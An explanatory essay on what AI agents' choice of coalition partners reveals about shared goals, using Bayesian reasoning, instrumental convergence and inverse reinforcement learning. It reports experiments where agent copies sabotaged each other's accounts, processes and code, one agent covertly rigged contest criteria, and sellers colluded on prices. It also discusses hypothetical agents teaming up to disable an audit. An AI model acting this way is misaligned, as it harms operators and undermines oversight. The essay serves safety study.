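# What AI agents' choice of coalition partners shows about shared goals

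## Partner choice and the meanings of "shared goals"

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task over several steps by taking actions such as running programs, editing files or sending messages. Most agents today run on a large language model, a network trained on a vast body of text to produce text. *Building Effective AI Agents*, a guide for companies from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes agents as suited to multistep processes whose path is not fixed in advance. Whom the agent works with is often not fixed either. It may start helpers, answer a stranger on a message board or ask a manager for access, and the people responsible for it can watch it do so.

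An AI agent's choice of coalition partners interests AI safety researchers because it is easier to observe than the agent's goals. People who band together often want the same thing. If this were also true of AI agents, then an agent that repeatedly chose copies of itself or unsupervised systems as partners would reveal something about its goals. But inferring goals from partners requires care, in good part because the phrase "shared goal" covers at least five different relations.

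### Agents, copies, families and coalitions

A developer trains a model once and can then run it as often as its computers allow. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, treat this ease of duplication as a fundamental fact about AI systems, with the cost of training spread over what may be millions of running instances. A copy of an agent is another running instance of the same model, though it may do a different job. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, define an agent by its model, its configuration and a profile of its skills. The configuration includes the system prompt, which is the operator's standing instructions, placed before everything else the model reads. Two copies can therefore have system prompts that differ as much as their operators like.

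A model family is broader than a set of copies because it includes models of every version and size that one developer offers under one name, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini.

A coalition is two or more agents, or agents and people, who coordinate their actions for a result that each prefers to acting alone. Guo and colleagues add that an agent can belong to only one coalition at a time, arguing that computing budgets and limits on how much text a model can take in prevent it from serving two within one task. Either way, members can have quite different reasons for joining, because each only has to do better inside the coalition than outside it.

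### Where agents pick their partners

In one common arrangement, an orchestrator agent splits up a job and hands the pieces to subagents that it starts itself. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives several examples: Claude Research coordinates a number of Claude instances, Claude Code passes subtasks to subagents, and Grok 4 Heavy runs several agents on one task in parallel. The product's design largely determines which agents the orchestrator works with. Claude Research starts more instances of Claude because its developer built it that way, so an observer learns nothing about the orchestrator's goals from that choice.

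Some experiments give agents more freedom to choose their partners. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes swarms of up to 80 agents that had twelve hours to build a fantasy game for the web. One version of the instructions only told the agents to form teams and work together, while others prescribed the types of team or named one agent chief executive. But even the agents that were free to form their own teams could choose only from copies of themselves.

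Agents have more potential partners on shared channels and in markets. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) mentions agents that review one another's code and agents that post on common message boards such as Moltbook. It also describes a hypothetical lending service whose agent negotiates with customers' agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, covers agents that organisations deploy across their own boundaries, where an agent can meet partners that its developer neither built nor picked. Some of this contact is unwelcome. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation) recounts how agents in the Hugging Face incident used exploits that other agents had posted on a message board.

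A single invented case can carry the distinctions from here on. An agent, the chooser, looks after a company's databases. It has more work than it can finish, and it may recruit one partner:

- a copy of itself that works in the finance department;
- a stronger model from another developer, which charges for its time;
- an older model on a test server, whose activity log nobody reads;
- the head of operations, a person who can approve spending and grant access.

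The people watching know what they told the chooser to do, but they do not know its final goal, which is whatever it wants for its own sake. They also cannot easily tell a final goal from an instrumental one, which the agent wants because it helps achieve something else. Here, "wants" refers only to the outcomes that an agent's choices tend to bring about, and leaves open whether the agent feels anything. If the chooser writes to the copy in finance, what might the two have in common?

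### Five relations under one name

Two agents may have the same final goal, so that both rank possible outcomes in the same order. For example, both might want a company's records to be accurate, no matter who corrects them. Either could then hand the whole job to a competent partner and lose nothing. Neither would need a contract or a payment, and the alliance would have no natural end. People who worry that AI systems might band together usually have this relation in mind. But agents with the same goal can still fail to cooperate, for instance because their strategies do not fit together. Hammond and colleagues call this miscoordination.

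An observer can more easily establish that two agents received the same instruction, because the instructions can be read. But an instruction shows what the operator wants, and an agent may follow it because it wants the result, because it wants approval, or only until it finds a better option. Two agents with identical prompts could follow them for different reasons and behave differently once those reasons favor different actions.

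Compatible goals are different goals that one joint plan can serve. The chooser wants faster queries, the head of operations wants a smaller bill, and a move to new servers gives both what they want. Most trade between people works like this. The partnership lasts as long as the plan serves both sides, and a cheaper but slower server would strain it.

A common obstacle or opponent is, strictly, a special case of compatible goals. Suppose a nightly audit slows the chooser's queries and would also expose what the model on the test server does during its idle hours. Both agents would like the audit gone, but they may agree about nothing else. The case deserves its own name because the obstacle will often be the overseer. People who see two agents working together against monitoring may easily assume that they have a common programme, when the agents share only a wish to avoid being monitored.

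An agent can also care about the partner itself, which requires no agreement about anything. Someone can drive a friend to a match with no interest in who wins. Cassel and colleagues call this welfare regard, a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm another, for the other's own sake and apart from its usefulness. In one of their tests, an agent working on a coding task sees a post from another agent that is struggling with an unrelated mathematical proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro offered practical help in 29 per cent of sessions. In a simpler version, Claude Opus 4.8 had to choose between its own task and helping. It stayed with its task when the other agent's message showed no more than moderate distress, and almost always helped when the message showed more.

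Cassel and colleagues claim only to have measured apparent regard. The help might come from a general habit of being helpful, an assumption that the other agent has the same goals, or a sense that both belong to one collective. It can therefore be hard to tell an agent that cares about its partner from one that shares the partner's goal, or assumes it does.

### Three hard cases

Two copies of the same model can each be told, in identical words, to maximise their own score, yet a point for one may be a point lost to the other. Anthropic put agents into a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the others do, but all end up worse off if all defect than if all cooperate. The agents could talk to each other. They settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which ruined their rewards.

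In another Anthropic experiment, three to eight sellers with identical costs each tried to maximise their own profit. With a private channel they agreed on price floors by the third round, and without any direct channel they matched each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Each seller would presumably have liked best to undercut the others while they kept their prices up. Compatible goals are therefore enough to explain the cartel, though someone who saw only the matching prices might think the sellers wanted the same thing.

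Anthropic told three instances of one model to rewrite the same software in a new programming language, but named a different language to each. At the start, none of them knew that the others existed. Over four hours, they assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that found and stopped rival processes, and planted code disguised as someone else's. All three had the same weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the goals they fought over came from their instructions.

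How the fights ended depended on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. A truce might suggest that the agents shared some value, such as a dislike of damaging a colleague's work. The apologies that some agents wrote are consistent with this but do not prove it. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the languages. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and took care that nobody noticed. It had found a compatible plan while still pursuing its own goal. The agents that lost these contests gave up their goals because they had committed to accepting the result.

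In the remaining case, two different models get the same instruction, such as to cut the cost of data storage by a fifth. The instruction concerns a single bill and mentions neither agent, so if both adopt it as their goal, they rank outcomes the same way on whatever it covers. But it doesn't settle whether they may delete old backups or should warn the people who use them, so those decisions depend on what each model brings from its training. Cassel and colleagues saw such gaps when they asked several models to build experiments on other models, including some experiments that gave the test subject an impossible task. The request did not mention protections. Claude gave the subject a way to leave in 29 per cent of cases, GPT-5.5 in 18 per cent and Gemini in 2 per cent. This suggests that a common instruction leaves some outcomes unranked, and that different models rank those outcomes differently.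 Even so, two different models with one instruction about the storage bill may have more of a shared goal than two copies of the same model that each count only their own points.

### Goals that refer to their holder

Philosophers explained why identical copies can be rivals long before language models existed. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) distinguished wanting the world to be a certain way (a desire *de dicto*) from wanting to have a certain property oneself (a desire *de se*), and argued that no set of *de dicto* desires amounts to a *de se* desire.

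David Lewis imagines two gods who know exactly which world they live in. One throws manna from the tallest mountain and the other throws thunderbolts from the coldest, but neither knows which of the two he is. Both are content with every detail of their world. If one of them began to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would want something more, but not a further fact about the world, since he already wants all of those facts to be as they are.

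Lewis also takes up an example of Quine's that fits copies even better. A cat chased by a dog wants to get onto a roof. Suppose a world contains many similar cats, one safe on its roof and another in the dog's jaws. The cat hopes for this world if it is the one on the roof and fears it if it is the one in the dog's jaws. The remedy is to let desires range over centred worlds, which are worlds with a marked position or inhabitant. Lewis says decision theory needs hardly any change beyond attaching probabilities and utilities to centred worlds.

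Let u(w, i) be the value of world w from the position of agent i. Agents A and B share a goal if they rank all worlds in the same order, meaning that for any worlds w and v, u(w, A) is greater than u(v, A) exactly when u(w, B) is greater than u(v, B). A goal about the storage bill meets this condition because its value does not depend on i. A self-regarding goal refers to its holder, as in "my task scores well", where u(w, i) is i's score in w. Suppose A scores 9 and B scores 2 in one world, and the scores are reversed in another. A prefers the first world and B prefers the second, so they do not share a goal, although both apply the same function u.

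So a researcher could find the same goal represented in the same way inside both copies and still not know whether they will cooperate. Lewis describes a parallel case for belief. Heimson, a madman, believes that he is David Hume, and his head may match Hume's in every respect that matters to the belief, yet Hume was right and Heimson is wrong. Copies with a self-regarding goal share a desire only in the sense that Heimson and Hume share a belief, and different outcomes would satisfy each copy.

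How far the two copies are opposed depends on how their scores are determined. If they compete for a fixed prize, they are rivals. If their scores are independent, neither has a reason to help or hinder the other. If one plan raises both scores, they can be allies for as long as it does.

Inferring that copies of the same model share a goal therefore assumes that the goal comes from the weights, not the instructions, and that it does not refer to the agent that has it. The first assumption failed in the fight over programming languages, and the second fails for the score-maximising copies. The second is also hard to check by observing behaviour. An agent that always works alone behaves the same way whether it wants the tests to pass or wants its own tests to pass, and the difference may show only when a second copy appears with its own tests.

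### What an agent counts as itself

The discussion so far assumed that "my" refers to one running instance. What the word covers is rarely in doubt for a person, but there are several candidates for a language model. *The Artificial Self* (Douglas et al., 2026) describes six. As summarised in *This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026), a model might take itself to be its weights, the present instance, a collective, a lineage of models, a character, or the whole system around the model. Loi cautions that a model does not make one of these boundaries real by adopting it. This matters less here than in a debate about personal identity, because an agent's choice of partner depends on the boundary it acts on, whether or not that boundary is the true one.

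If A counts B as itself, "my score" in A's goal includes B's score. If B also counts A as itself, both value the same total, and the rivals become a team even though their instructions haven't changed. If only A does this, A will make sacrifices for B that B has no reason to return.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested what happens when training sets what a model means by "I". They trained separate versions of each of five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on 1,200 short dialogues that stated what "I" refers to. An independent model checked that the dialogues expressed no preference, intention or value judgement. Hao and Ho then asked the models about another deployment with the same weights, context, objective and preferences. They also proposed shutting down the present deployment and giving its work either to that identical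 deployment or to an unrelated one. Separately, they proposed making another copy that would not help with the task.

| What "I" refers to | Identical deployment "is me" | Approves handover to identical deployment | Approves handover to unrelated deployment | Approves a further copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| This running instance | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |
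| The weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| The model family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| The goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| The preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |

Without the added training the models almost never called a perfect duplicate themselves, and they approved a handover to it somewhat less often than a handover to a stranger. That is a poor start for the idea that copies side with each other by nature. With the training, a model that identified with something copyable became readier to give way to its duplicate and, in every case except the goal version, much less ready to give way to anyone else. (The family figure of 39 per cent is probably too low. Many of the "no" answers called the two deployments parts of one self.)

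The models answered multiple-choice questions about imagined situations, and each version was trained only once, so the results measure what the models say they would approve, not whom they would recruit. Still, where the chooser in the company's database draws the boundary around itself would matter a great deal. If it identifies with its weights, it has a reason to favour the copy in finance, including that copy's score. If it identifies with its model family, it also has a reason to favour older and newer models in that family. If it identifies with its goal, it would count any system that pursues that goal as itself, including the other developer's model, and treat a copy with a different objective as an outsider. Cassel and colleagues raise a similar possibility about agents that gave up some of their own task scores to help a swarm. If those agents identified with the swarm, they were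 helping what they took to be themselves, even though they appeared to be making a sacrifice for others.

### Rival explanations for a choice of partner

When the chooser writes to one of its four candidates, then, a shared goal is one explanation among several:

- Shared goal: the partner ranks outcomes as the chooser does, so whatever the partner achieves serves the chooser too.
- Complementary capability: the partner has a skill, a resource or a form of access that the chooser lacks.
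- Predictability: the chooser can foresee what the partner will do, as it often could with a copy, given that 18 of 30 agents on one model in an Anthropic experiment gave a branch of their code the same name.
- Family favouritism: the chooser treats the partner better because it carries the chooser's own model name, much as the agents that Lee (2026), in *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, studied favoured others with the same meaningless group label, but only when the labels were visible.
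- Freedom from oversight: the partner can do things that the chooser's own supervisors would notice or stop.

A theory of coalitions can omit the first of these entirely. In the model of Guo and colleagues, a coalition's value is the best skill its members can muster in each area, minus a coordination penalty that grows faster than the group. The value does not depend on what the members want. The five explanations are also compatible with one another. The copy in finance may be congenial, predictable and of the right family, and it may also have a password that the chooser needs.

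## Why one choice of partner fits many goals

An observer sees the same message whatever reason the database agent has for sending it to the copy in finance. Writing down what a partner is worth to the agent that picks it helps explain how very different reasons can lead to the same choice.

### What a partner is worth

Let the value of partner j to agent i be

V = p × u − L

where p is the chance that the joint project succeeds, u is what its result is worth to i, and L is the loss that i should expect because the partner may betray it, refuse to help or expose the plan. A shared goal can raise u, since a partner that wants the same result will look after details that the plan left out. It can also lower L, since a partner that ranks outcomes as i does has no motive to betray i. But other things move the same quantities. A rare skill raises p or u, familiarity raises p, and an enforceable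 contract lowers L.

Suppose that two companies each run a database agent, and that each agent must choose either a copy of itself or a model from an outside developer as a partner. Agent S and its copy share the goal of keeping company records accurate, but S's operator has configured the copy quite differently, so the two may get in each other's way. Agent N and its copy do not share a goal, because each wants its own tasks to score well. They are configured almost identically, though, so N can predict most of what its copy will do.

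| Agent and partner | p | u | L | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S with its copy (shared goal) | 0.7 | 10 | 1 | 6.0 |
| N with its copy (predictable, goal not shared) | 0.9 | 7 | 0.5 | 5.8 |
| S or N with the outside model | 0.9 | 7 | 2 | 4.3 |

Both agents choose the copy. An observer learns only that p × u − L is higher for the copy than for the outside model, which is one inequality with three unknowns on each side. S's 6.0 and N's 5.8 also don't show that S prefers its copy more strongly than N does, because each agent's u and L are on its own scale. Multiplying all of S's u and L values by a hundred would not change its choices.

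The agents choose different partners only when conditions change. If the operators gave both copies new goals but left their ways of working alone, S's u would fall from 10 to 7 and its V to 3.9, so S would switch to the outside model. N would stay with its copy, at a V of 5.8, because it never relied on the copy wanting the same thing. Testing agents in several settings can therefore reveal differences that a single choice does not.

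### How far a choice should move an observer

A choice that fits several explanations can still make one of them slightly more probable. An observer can use Bayes' rule to calculate by how much. They start with a prior, the probability they gave to shared goals before the agent chose, and then compare how probable the choice would be with and without shared goals.

Take a prior of 0.20. Suppose that agents choose a copy with probability 0.90 if the goals are shared and 0.75 if they are not (these figures are again illustrative, as are all the probabilities in this example). After seeing an agent choose a copy, the observer should believe in shared goals with probability

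(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.75) = 0.18 / 0.78 ≈ 0.23

The choice has moved the observer by three percentage points. Now suppose that the agent passes over better candidates and recruits a weaker partner, at a cost to its own task. Let the probability of this be 0.30 if the two share a goal and 0.03 if they do not. Then the result is

(0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.03) = 0.06 / 0.084 ≈ 0.71

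Most agents would not make the choice that requires a sacrifice, even for a partner with the same goal. But that choice is much better evidence of a shared goal than choosing a copy is, because a shared goal makes it ten times as probable and makes choosing a copy only 1.2 times as probable. A choice is diagnostic when this ratio is high.

With the same figures, an observer who sees an agent turn down its copy should lower their estimate from 0.20 to 0.09. So a refusal would be more informative than an acceptance, although people who worry about AI coalitions mostly look for acceptances.

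Ten choices of a copy are unlikely to be independent pieces of evidence. If N picks its copy on Monday because it can predict the copy, it will pick it on Tuesday for the same reason. After the first few choices, the observer can expect the next one under either hypothesis, so seeing it adds almost nothing. Ten independent choices would instead compound the ratio of 1.2 to about 6.2 and raise the probability to 0.61.

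The choice of a weaker partner is not safe evidence either, because the 0.03 assumes that the agent has hardly any other reason to want that partner. If the partner is an older model from the agent's own family, and favouritism raises the 0.03 to 0.20, the observer's estimate should be 0.27 instead of 0.71. The observer therefore has to rule out other reasons for the choice, as well as show that the agent gave something up by making it.

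Ramachandran and Amir developed the general form of this calculation. They combine prior knowledge with an expert's observed actions to calculate a probability distribution over all the reward functions the expert might have. A reward function gives each action or situation a numerical score for how good it is. The two hypotheses above are a crude version of such a distribution that groups together every goal the partner does not share.

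### From useful resources to useful partners

Choosing a copy is weak evidence of a shared goal because we assume that agents would pick a copy with probability 0.75 even without one. One reason to assume this is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals give agents reasons to pursue the same means.

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. His standard example, developed at length in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It would benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors, although neither is part of its goal. If others hold these resources, the robot has a reason to obtain them. One way is trade, though Omohundro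 also lists manipulation, theft and murder.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the instrumental convergence thesis its usual form, which is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because these would raise their chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations. He also noted that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for its own intelligence and knowledge. A partner who supplies that advice can therefore take the place of those resources.

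Neither of them was writing about how to infer goals from coalitions, but their reasoning extends to partners:

1. Capable, reliable and influential partners help with most final goals.
2. Agents that are good at choosing means will therefore tend to choose the same partners, even if their final goals differ.
3. So an agent's choice of such a partner reveals little about its final goal.

*Instrumental convergence*, an article on the forum LessWrong, gives a comparable example in which aliens have built a superconducting cable. Someone who doesn't know the aliens' final goal can still see why they might have wanted the cable, because so many projects need energy. For the same reason, that person couldn't tell from the cable whether the aliens were making cars or computers.

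An agent won't necessarily choose a partner who would help it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes between what would be valuable to have and what would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many ends, but trying to become one may not be rational, given the time it would take and the chance of failure. Likewise, the database agent might do better with the head of operations on its side and still have good reason not to ask, because the request could take days and prompt questions about why the agent wants more access. In the value model, these drawbacks reduce p or add to L.

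Some goals give an agent little reason to seek a partner. One of Gallow's imagined agents wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and stopping to gather resources would delay the delivery. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Such an agent would presumably avoid a partner that charges for its time.

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The value model uses a simple account, in which a partner promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. This seems adequate for a storage bill, where everyone can agree on what counts as success. It is less clearly adequate for an agent with a vague goal, such as being helpful.

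### Do agents with different goals choose alike?

Gallow also tests how far goals converge on the same choices. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are unknown to us, and represents them as a function D that gives each possible world a number. We draw D at random, without favouring any world. Each world's number has the same expected value, is distributed symmetrically around it, and is independent of the number for any other world. Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which for an act A is the sum of D(W) × P_A(W) over all worlds W, where P_A(W) is the probability of W given A.

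Gallow proves that, for any two acts, random desires are as likely to favour the first as the second. So if Sia's only options were to recruit a capable partner or work alone, we should consider them equally likely, however capable the partner.

With three or more options, some biases appear, and one of them is relevant to copies. If the value of each world follows the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ, then the standard deviation of an act's expected utility is σ times the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities P_A(W). This root is 1 if the act is certain to produce one world, and it shrinks as the act spreads its probability over more worlds. The root is about 0.91 for a partner that leads to one outcome with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and about 0.71 for a partner that makes two outcomes equally likely. The more predictable act is therefore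 more likely to have an extreme expected utility, which makes it more likely to be the best option on the list and also more likely to be the worst.

So Sia is somewhat biased towards acts that leave less to chance, and she may therefore be more likely to choose a predictable copy as a partner, even when we know nothing about her goals. But the bias can be modest. In Gallow's example with three acts, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. A predictable partner also does not guarantee a predictable result, since the joint project may depend on how other people respond to it.

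Gallow finds two further biases in decisions that unfold over several steps. Sia tends to favour acts that leave her more choices later, which might lead her to pick an influential partner who can give her more options. Gallow warns that this is not the same as seeking power or safety, because a risky act can also lead to many later choices. In many simple cases, Sia also tends to keep her present desires, which would count against a partner who might have her retrained. However, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, so this second bias is in dispute.

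Others share Gallow's doubts. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad challenges the appeal to instrumental convergence in arguments that AI systems will seek power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider it an open question exactly how strong convergence arguments are, and point out that an AI could want power, but not enough to go to extremes for it. Similarly, an agent may have some reason to recruit the head of operations as a partner, but a stronger reason to finish its work by noon.

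These objections would make a choice of partner better evidence of a shared goal, because they imply that agents with different goals agree less often on a partner. Suppose that the database agent has four candidates, and that an agent that shares no goal with its copy would pick each of them equally often. It would then choose the copy with probability 0.25 instead of 0.75. If an agent that does share a goal still chooses the copy with probability 0.90, an observer who sees that choice should raise the probability of a shared goal from 0.20 to 0.47. Gallow's work was meant to weaken one argument for alarm about AI, that almost any superintelligence will seek the same dangerous means, but applied to partner choice it would also make a shared goal easier to detect.

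But random desires are a poor guide to the agents that companies run. Gallow grants that it is fair to suspect that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to perform that task than to want some arbitrary thing, but sets this worry aside to examine Bostrom's argument. Developers train agents to finish work that people give them, and most such work goes better with a competent helper, so agents with different tasks plausibly agree about partners far more often than agents with random desires like Sia's would. This agreement would come from what the agents have in common through training and not from rationality alone, so an observer would need to measure its extent, for example by giving agents goals that differ in known ways and counting how often they pick the same partner.

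Even strong agreement among agents on which partners to choose would support the argument's conclusion only for partners that are capable, reliable and influential. The argument doesn't cover an agent that gives up part of its own score to work with a weak, unreliable and powerless partner. Agents can also agree for other reasons, such as joint production rewarding partners of similar skill.

### When a shared goal is what makes a partner useful

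Unlike money and computing power, partners have goals of their own. A tutor hired by the chess robot, for example, might sell the robot's plans to its opponent. Bostrom acknowledged that other powerful agents complicate the convergent reasons in ways nobody fully understood.

The most serious objection to the argument starts from the danger that a partner will turn against you. A partner with the same goal has no motive to do so, which makes it valuable whatever the goal is. An agent that wants accurate records should look for a partner that also wants accurate records, and an agent that wants low bills should look for one that wants low bills. All agents can agree on which partner is the most capable, but agents with different goals would choose different partners to match those goals, so their choices would reveal their goals after all.

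An agent that knew what every candidate wanted would have a strong reason to sort them by goal. In the value model, the outside model is worth only 4.3 to agent S, largely because L is 2. If the outside model shared S's goal and L fell to 0.2, it would be worth 6.1, slightly more than S's own copy, even if u stayed the same.

But the agent usually doesn't know a candidate's goal and has to infer it from what the candidate does and says, which is the same problem the observer has. Omohundro's discussion of replication suggests that this doubt remains even when the candidate is a copy of the agent. Omohundro expects systems to copy themselves as protection against loss, but also expects each copy to keep protecting itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. An agent's choice therefore shows, at best, what it believes about the partner's goal. That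 belief may be wrong, and the partner may have encouraged the mistake.

Agents can also cooperate without a shared goal. People do this with strangers every day, because contracts, monitoring and repeated dealings discourage betrayal. AI agents might have further options. Bostrom suggests that an agent could make honouring its earlier commitments a final goal and let others verify this. Both parties would then want to keep the deal, even if their other goals still differed. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes a harsher option, which he credits to Carl Shulman. An agent gives itself the goal of retaliating against anyone who harms it, even when doing so harms the agent too, and reveals this goal to deter others.

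Suppose a contract lowers the L of the outside model from 2 to 0.4 for both S and N, which raises the model's value to 5.9. N valued its copy at 5.8 because it was predictable, so it switches to the outside model, while S stays with its copy at 6.0. The numbers are made up, so the 0.1 gap means little, but better protection against betrayal does leave fewer agents choosing a copy merely for safety. If an agent still prefers its copy, that is somewhat better evidence of a shared goal, provided the copy isn't simply better at the job.

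Each substitute works only under certain conditions. A contract needs someone to enforce it, and two agents that have agreed to disable an audit can't realistically ask the company's lawyers to do that. Monitoring requires the agent to understand what its partner is doing, which is hard if the partner is much more capable, and it comes too late if the partner can betray the agent in one irreversible step. Repeated dealings offer little protection against a partner that expects to be shut down tomorrow. Bostrom's verifiable commitment works only if the other party can inspect the agent's goals, and Omohundro's threat only if the other party believes it.

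The objection is therefore strongest for projects that are secret, happen only once and cannot be undone. An agent planning such a project would have good reason to want a partner that shares its goal, and the people overseeing it would have good reason to study whom it picked. Even then, other things can keep a partner loyal. If the old model on the test server has been using the company's computers for something forbidden, it would lose as much from an investigation as the database agent would, which may deter it from reporting the plan. A shared goal also doesn't reduce some of the risks in L. For example, a partner with the same goal may expose the plan unintentionally if the security team reads its logs every morning.

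### How much behaviour can reveal about goals

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have studied the general form of this problem. They try to recover a reward function from a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation, or from examples of behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that earns as much reward as possible.

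Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified the main difficulty as degeneracy, which means that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the simplest example, a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell proposed picking the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives an answer that is useful for many purposes, but it does not show that the other reward functions are false.

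Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward function. They offer a resolution for problems with entropy regularisation, in which an agent also gains from keeping its choices somewhat random. Such an agent picks better options more often without always picking the best one, so how often it picks each option helps show how much better that option is. This suggests that an agent that chooses its copy as a partner in 60 out of 100 runs may reveal more about the strength of its preference than one that chooses it every time. But if both p and u contribute to the preference, measuring its strength precisely does not show how much each contributes.

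All of this assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants, or at least that the observer knows how it falls short. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore its input and always produce that policy.

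Suppose that the database agent always writes to its copy. Their construction yields three simple accounts that fit this behaviour perfectly:

- The agent cares about nothing, and its planner produces a message to the copy whatever the reward.
- The agent values writing to the copy in itself, and its planner takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward.
- The agent assigns a negative reward to writing to the copy, and its planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

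The third account is absurd as a theory of a person, but the first could be true of a language model, which may write to a copy because its training made the copy's name a likely thing to write next. In that case V would play no part in the choice, and it would be a mistake to ask which of p, u and L decided it.

A natural reply is to prefer the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the reward and the planner. Accounts like the three above are among the simplest that fit, since each needs little more than the policy itself. The account that a sensible person would give, with real goals and recognisable biases, is likely to be more complex. And for any such account there is another of about the same complexity in which the agent wants the exact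 opposite. (The result depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.)

They conclude that observers need assumptions about the agent's goals or its planning that they cannot get from behaviour alone. People evidently have such assumptions about one another, because they often agree on who is acting irrationally. It is doubtful that the same assumptions suit AI agents. Someone who always sits with the same colleague at lunch probably likes the colleague, but this inference relies on long experience of people. Observers of AI agents have had much less time to learn what a favourite partner usually means. They have other evidence, such as the agent's instructions and how its developer trained it, which can make some explanations far more plausible than others.

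In practice, observers also know less than these results require. Armstrong and Mindermann assume perfect knowledge of the policy, meaning what the agent would do in every situation, but someone who reads one message to the finance department knows only one action in one situation. To establish a shared goal, the observer must also work out what both agents want.

Some ambiguities are harmless, though. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number leaves the agent's ranking of outcomes unchanged, so an observer doesn't need to detect the change. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) builds a general framework on this idea. It identifies which changes to a reward function would leave a given kind of data unchanged, and which would make no difference to the task the reward function will be used for. If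 every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer for the task, the remaining uncertainty doesn't matter.

If conditions stay the same, an operator can predict whom the database agent will write to tomorrow without knowing why it prefers its copy, since S and N will both write to the copy. But an operator who is about to give the copy a different goal needs to know the reason, because N will keep working with the copy and S will look for another partner.

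## Complementary capability and similar partners

Which agents pair up depends partly on how a job combines the partners' abilities and on who is free at the time. So when an agent picks a partner much like itself, it may be wrong to infer that the two want the same thing or that the agent prefers similar partners.

For some jobs, agents that look for useful partners should end up in mixed pairs, because a partner with a complementary capability, such as the head of operations who can approve spending, differs from the chooser in at least one respect. Other jobs bring similar agents together.

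### How the job sorts the workers

The economist Gary Becker, studying who marries whom, showed that the best way to pair people depends on how their traits combine. Suppose four workers, two with skill 1 and two with skill 2, have to work in pairs. If a pair's output is the product of its members' skills, two pairs of equals produce 1 + 4 = 5, while two mixed pairs produce 2 + 2 = 4, so pairing equals is better. If a pair's output is instead the higher of its two skills, pairs of equals produce 1 + 2 = 3 and mixed pairs produce 2 + 2 = 4, so mixing is better. The workers don't care in either case whether their partners are similar, so the difference in pairing comes from the job.

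Which pairing produces more depends on how a partner's skill changes the value of a worker's own. When skills multiply, replacing a worker of skill 1 with one of skill 2 adds 1 to the output of a weak partner and 2 to the output of a strong one. When only the higher skill counts, the replacement adds 1 beside a weak partner and nothing beside a strong one. Economists call the first case complementarity. The term is confusing here because complementarity in their sense brings similar workers together, whereas a complementary capability is one the chooser lacks. If output were the sum of the two skills, pairing similar workers and pairing dissimilar ones would both produce 6, so there would be no reason to prefer either.

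These sums assume a planner who wants the largest total. Workers who choose for themselves form the same pairs, but not all of them get the partner they want. Suppose a pair's output is the product of its members' skills, and partners share it equally. A strong worker earns 2 with a strong partner and 1 with a weak one, so the two strong workers choose each other. A weak worker would earn 1 with a strong partner and only 0.5 with a weak one, so the weak workers pair with each other only because they can't get a strong partner. A weak worker can't attract a strong one by offering a larger share, because a mixed pair produces only 2 in total, which the strong worker already earns. An observer would see two pairs of similar workers, even though both members of the weak pair wanted a partner unlike themselves.

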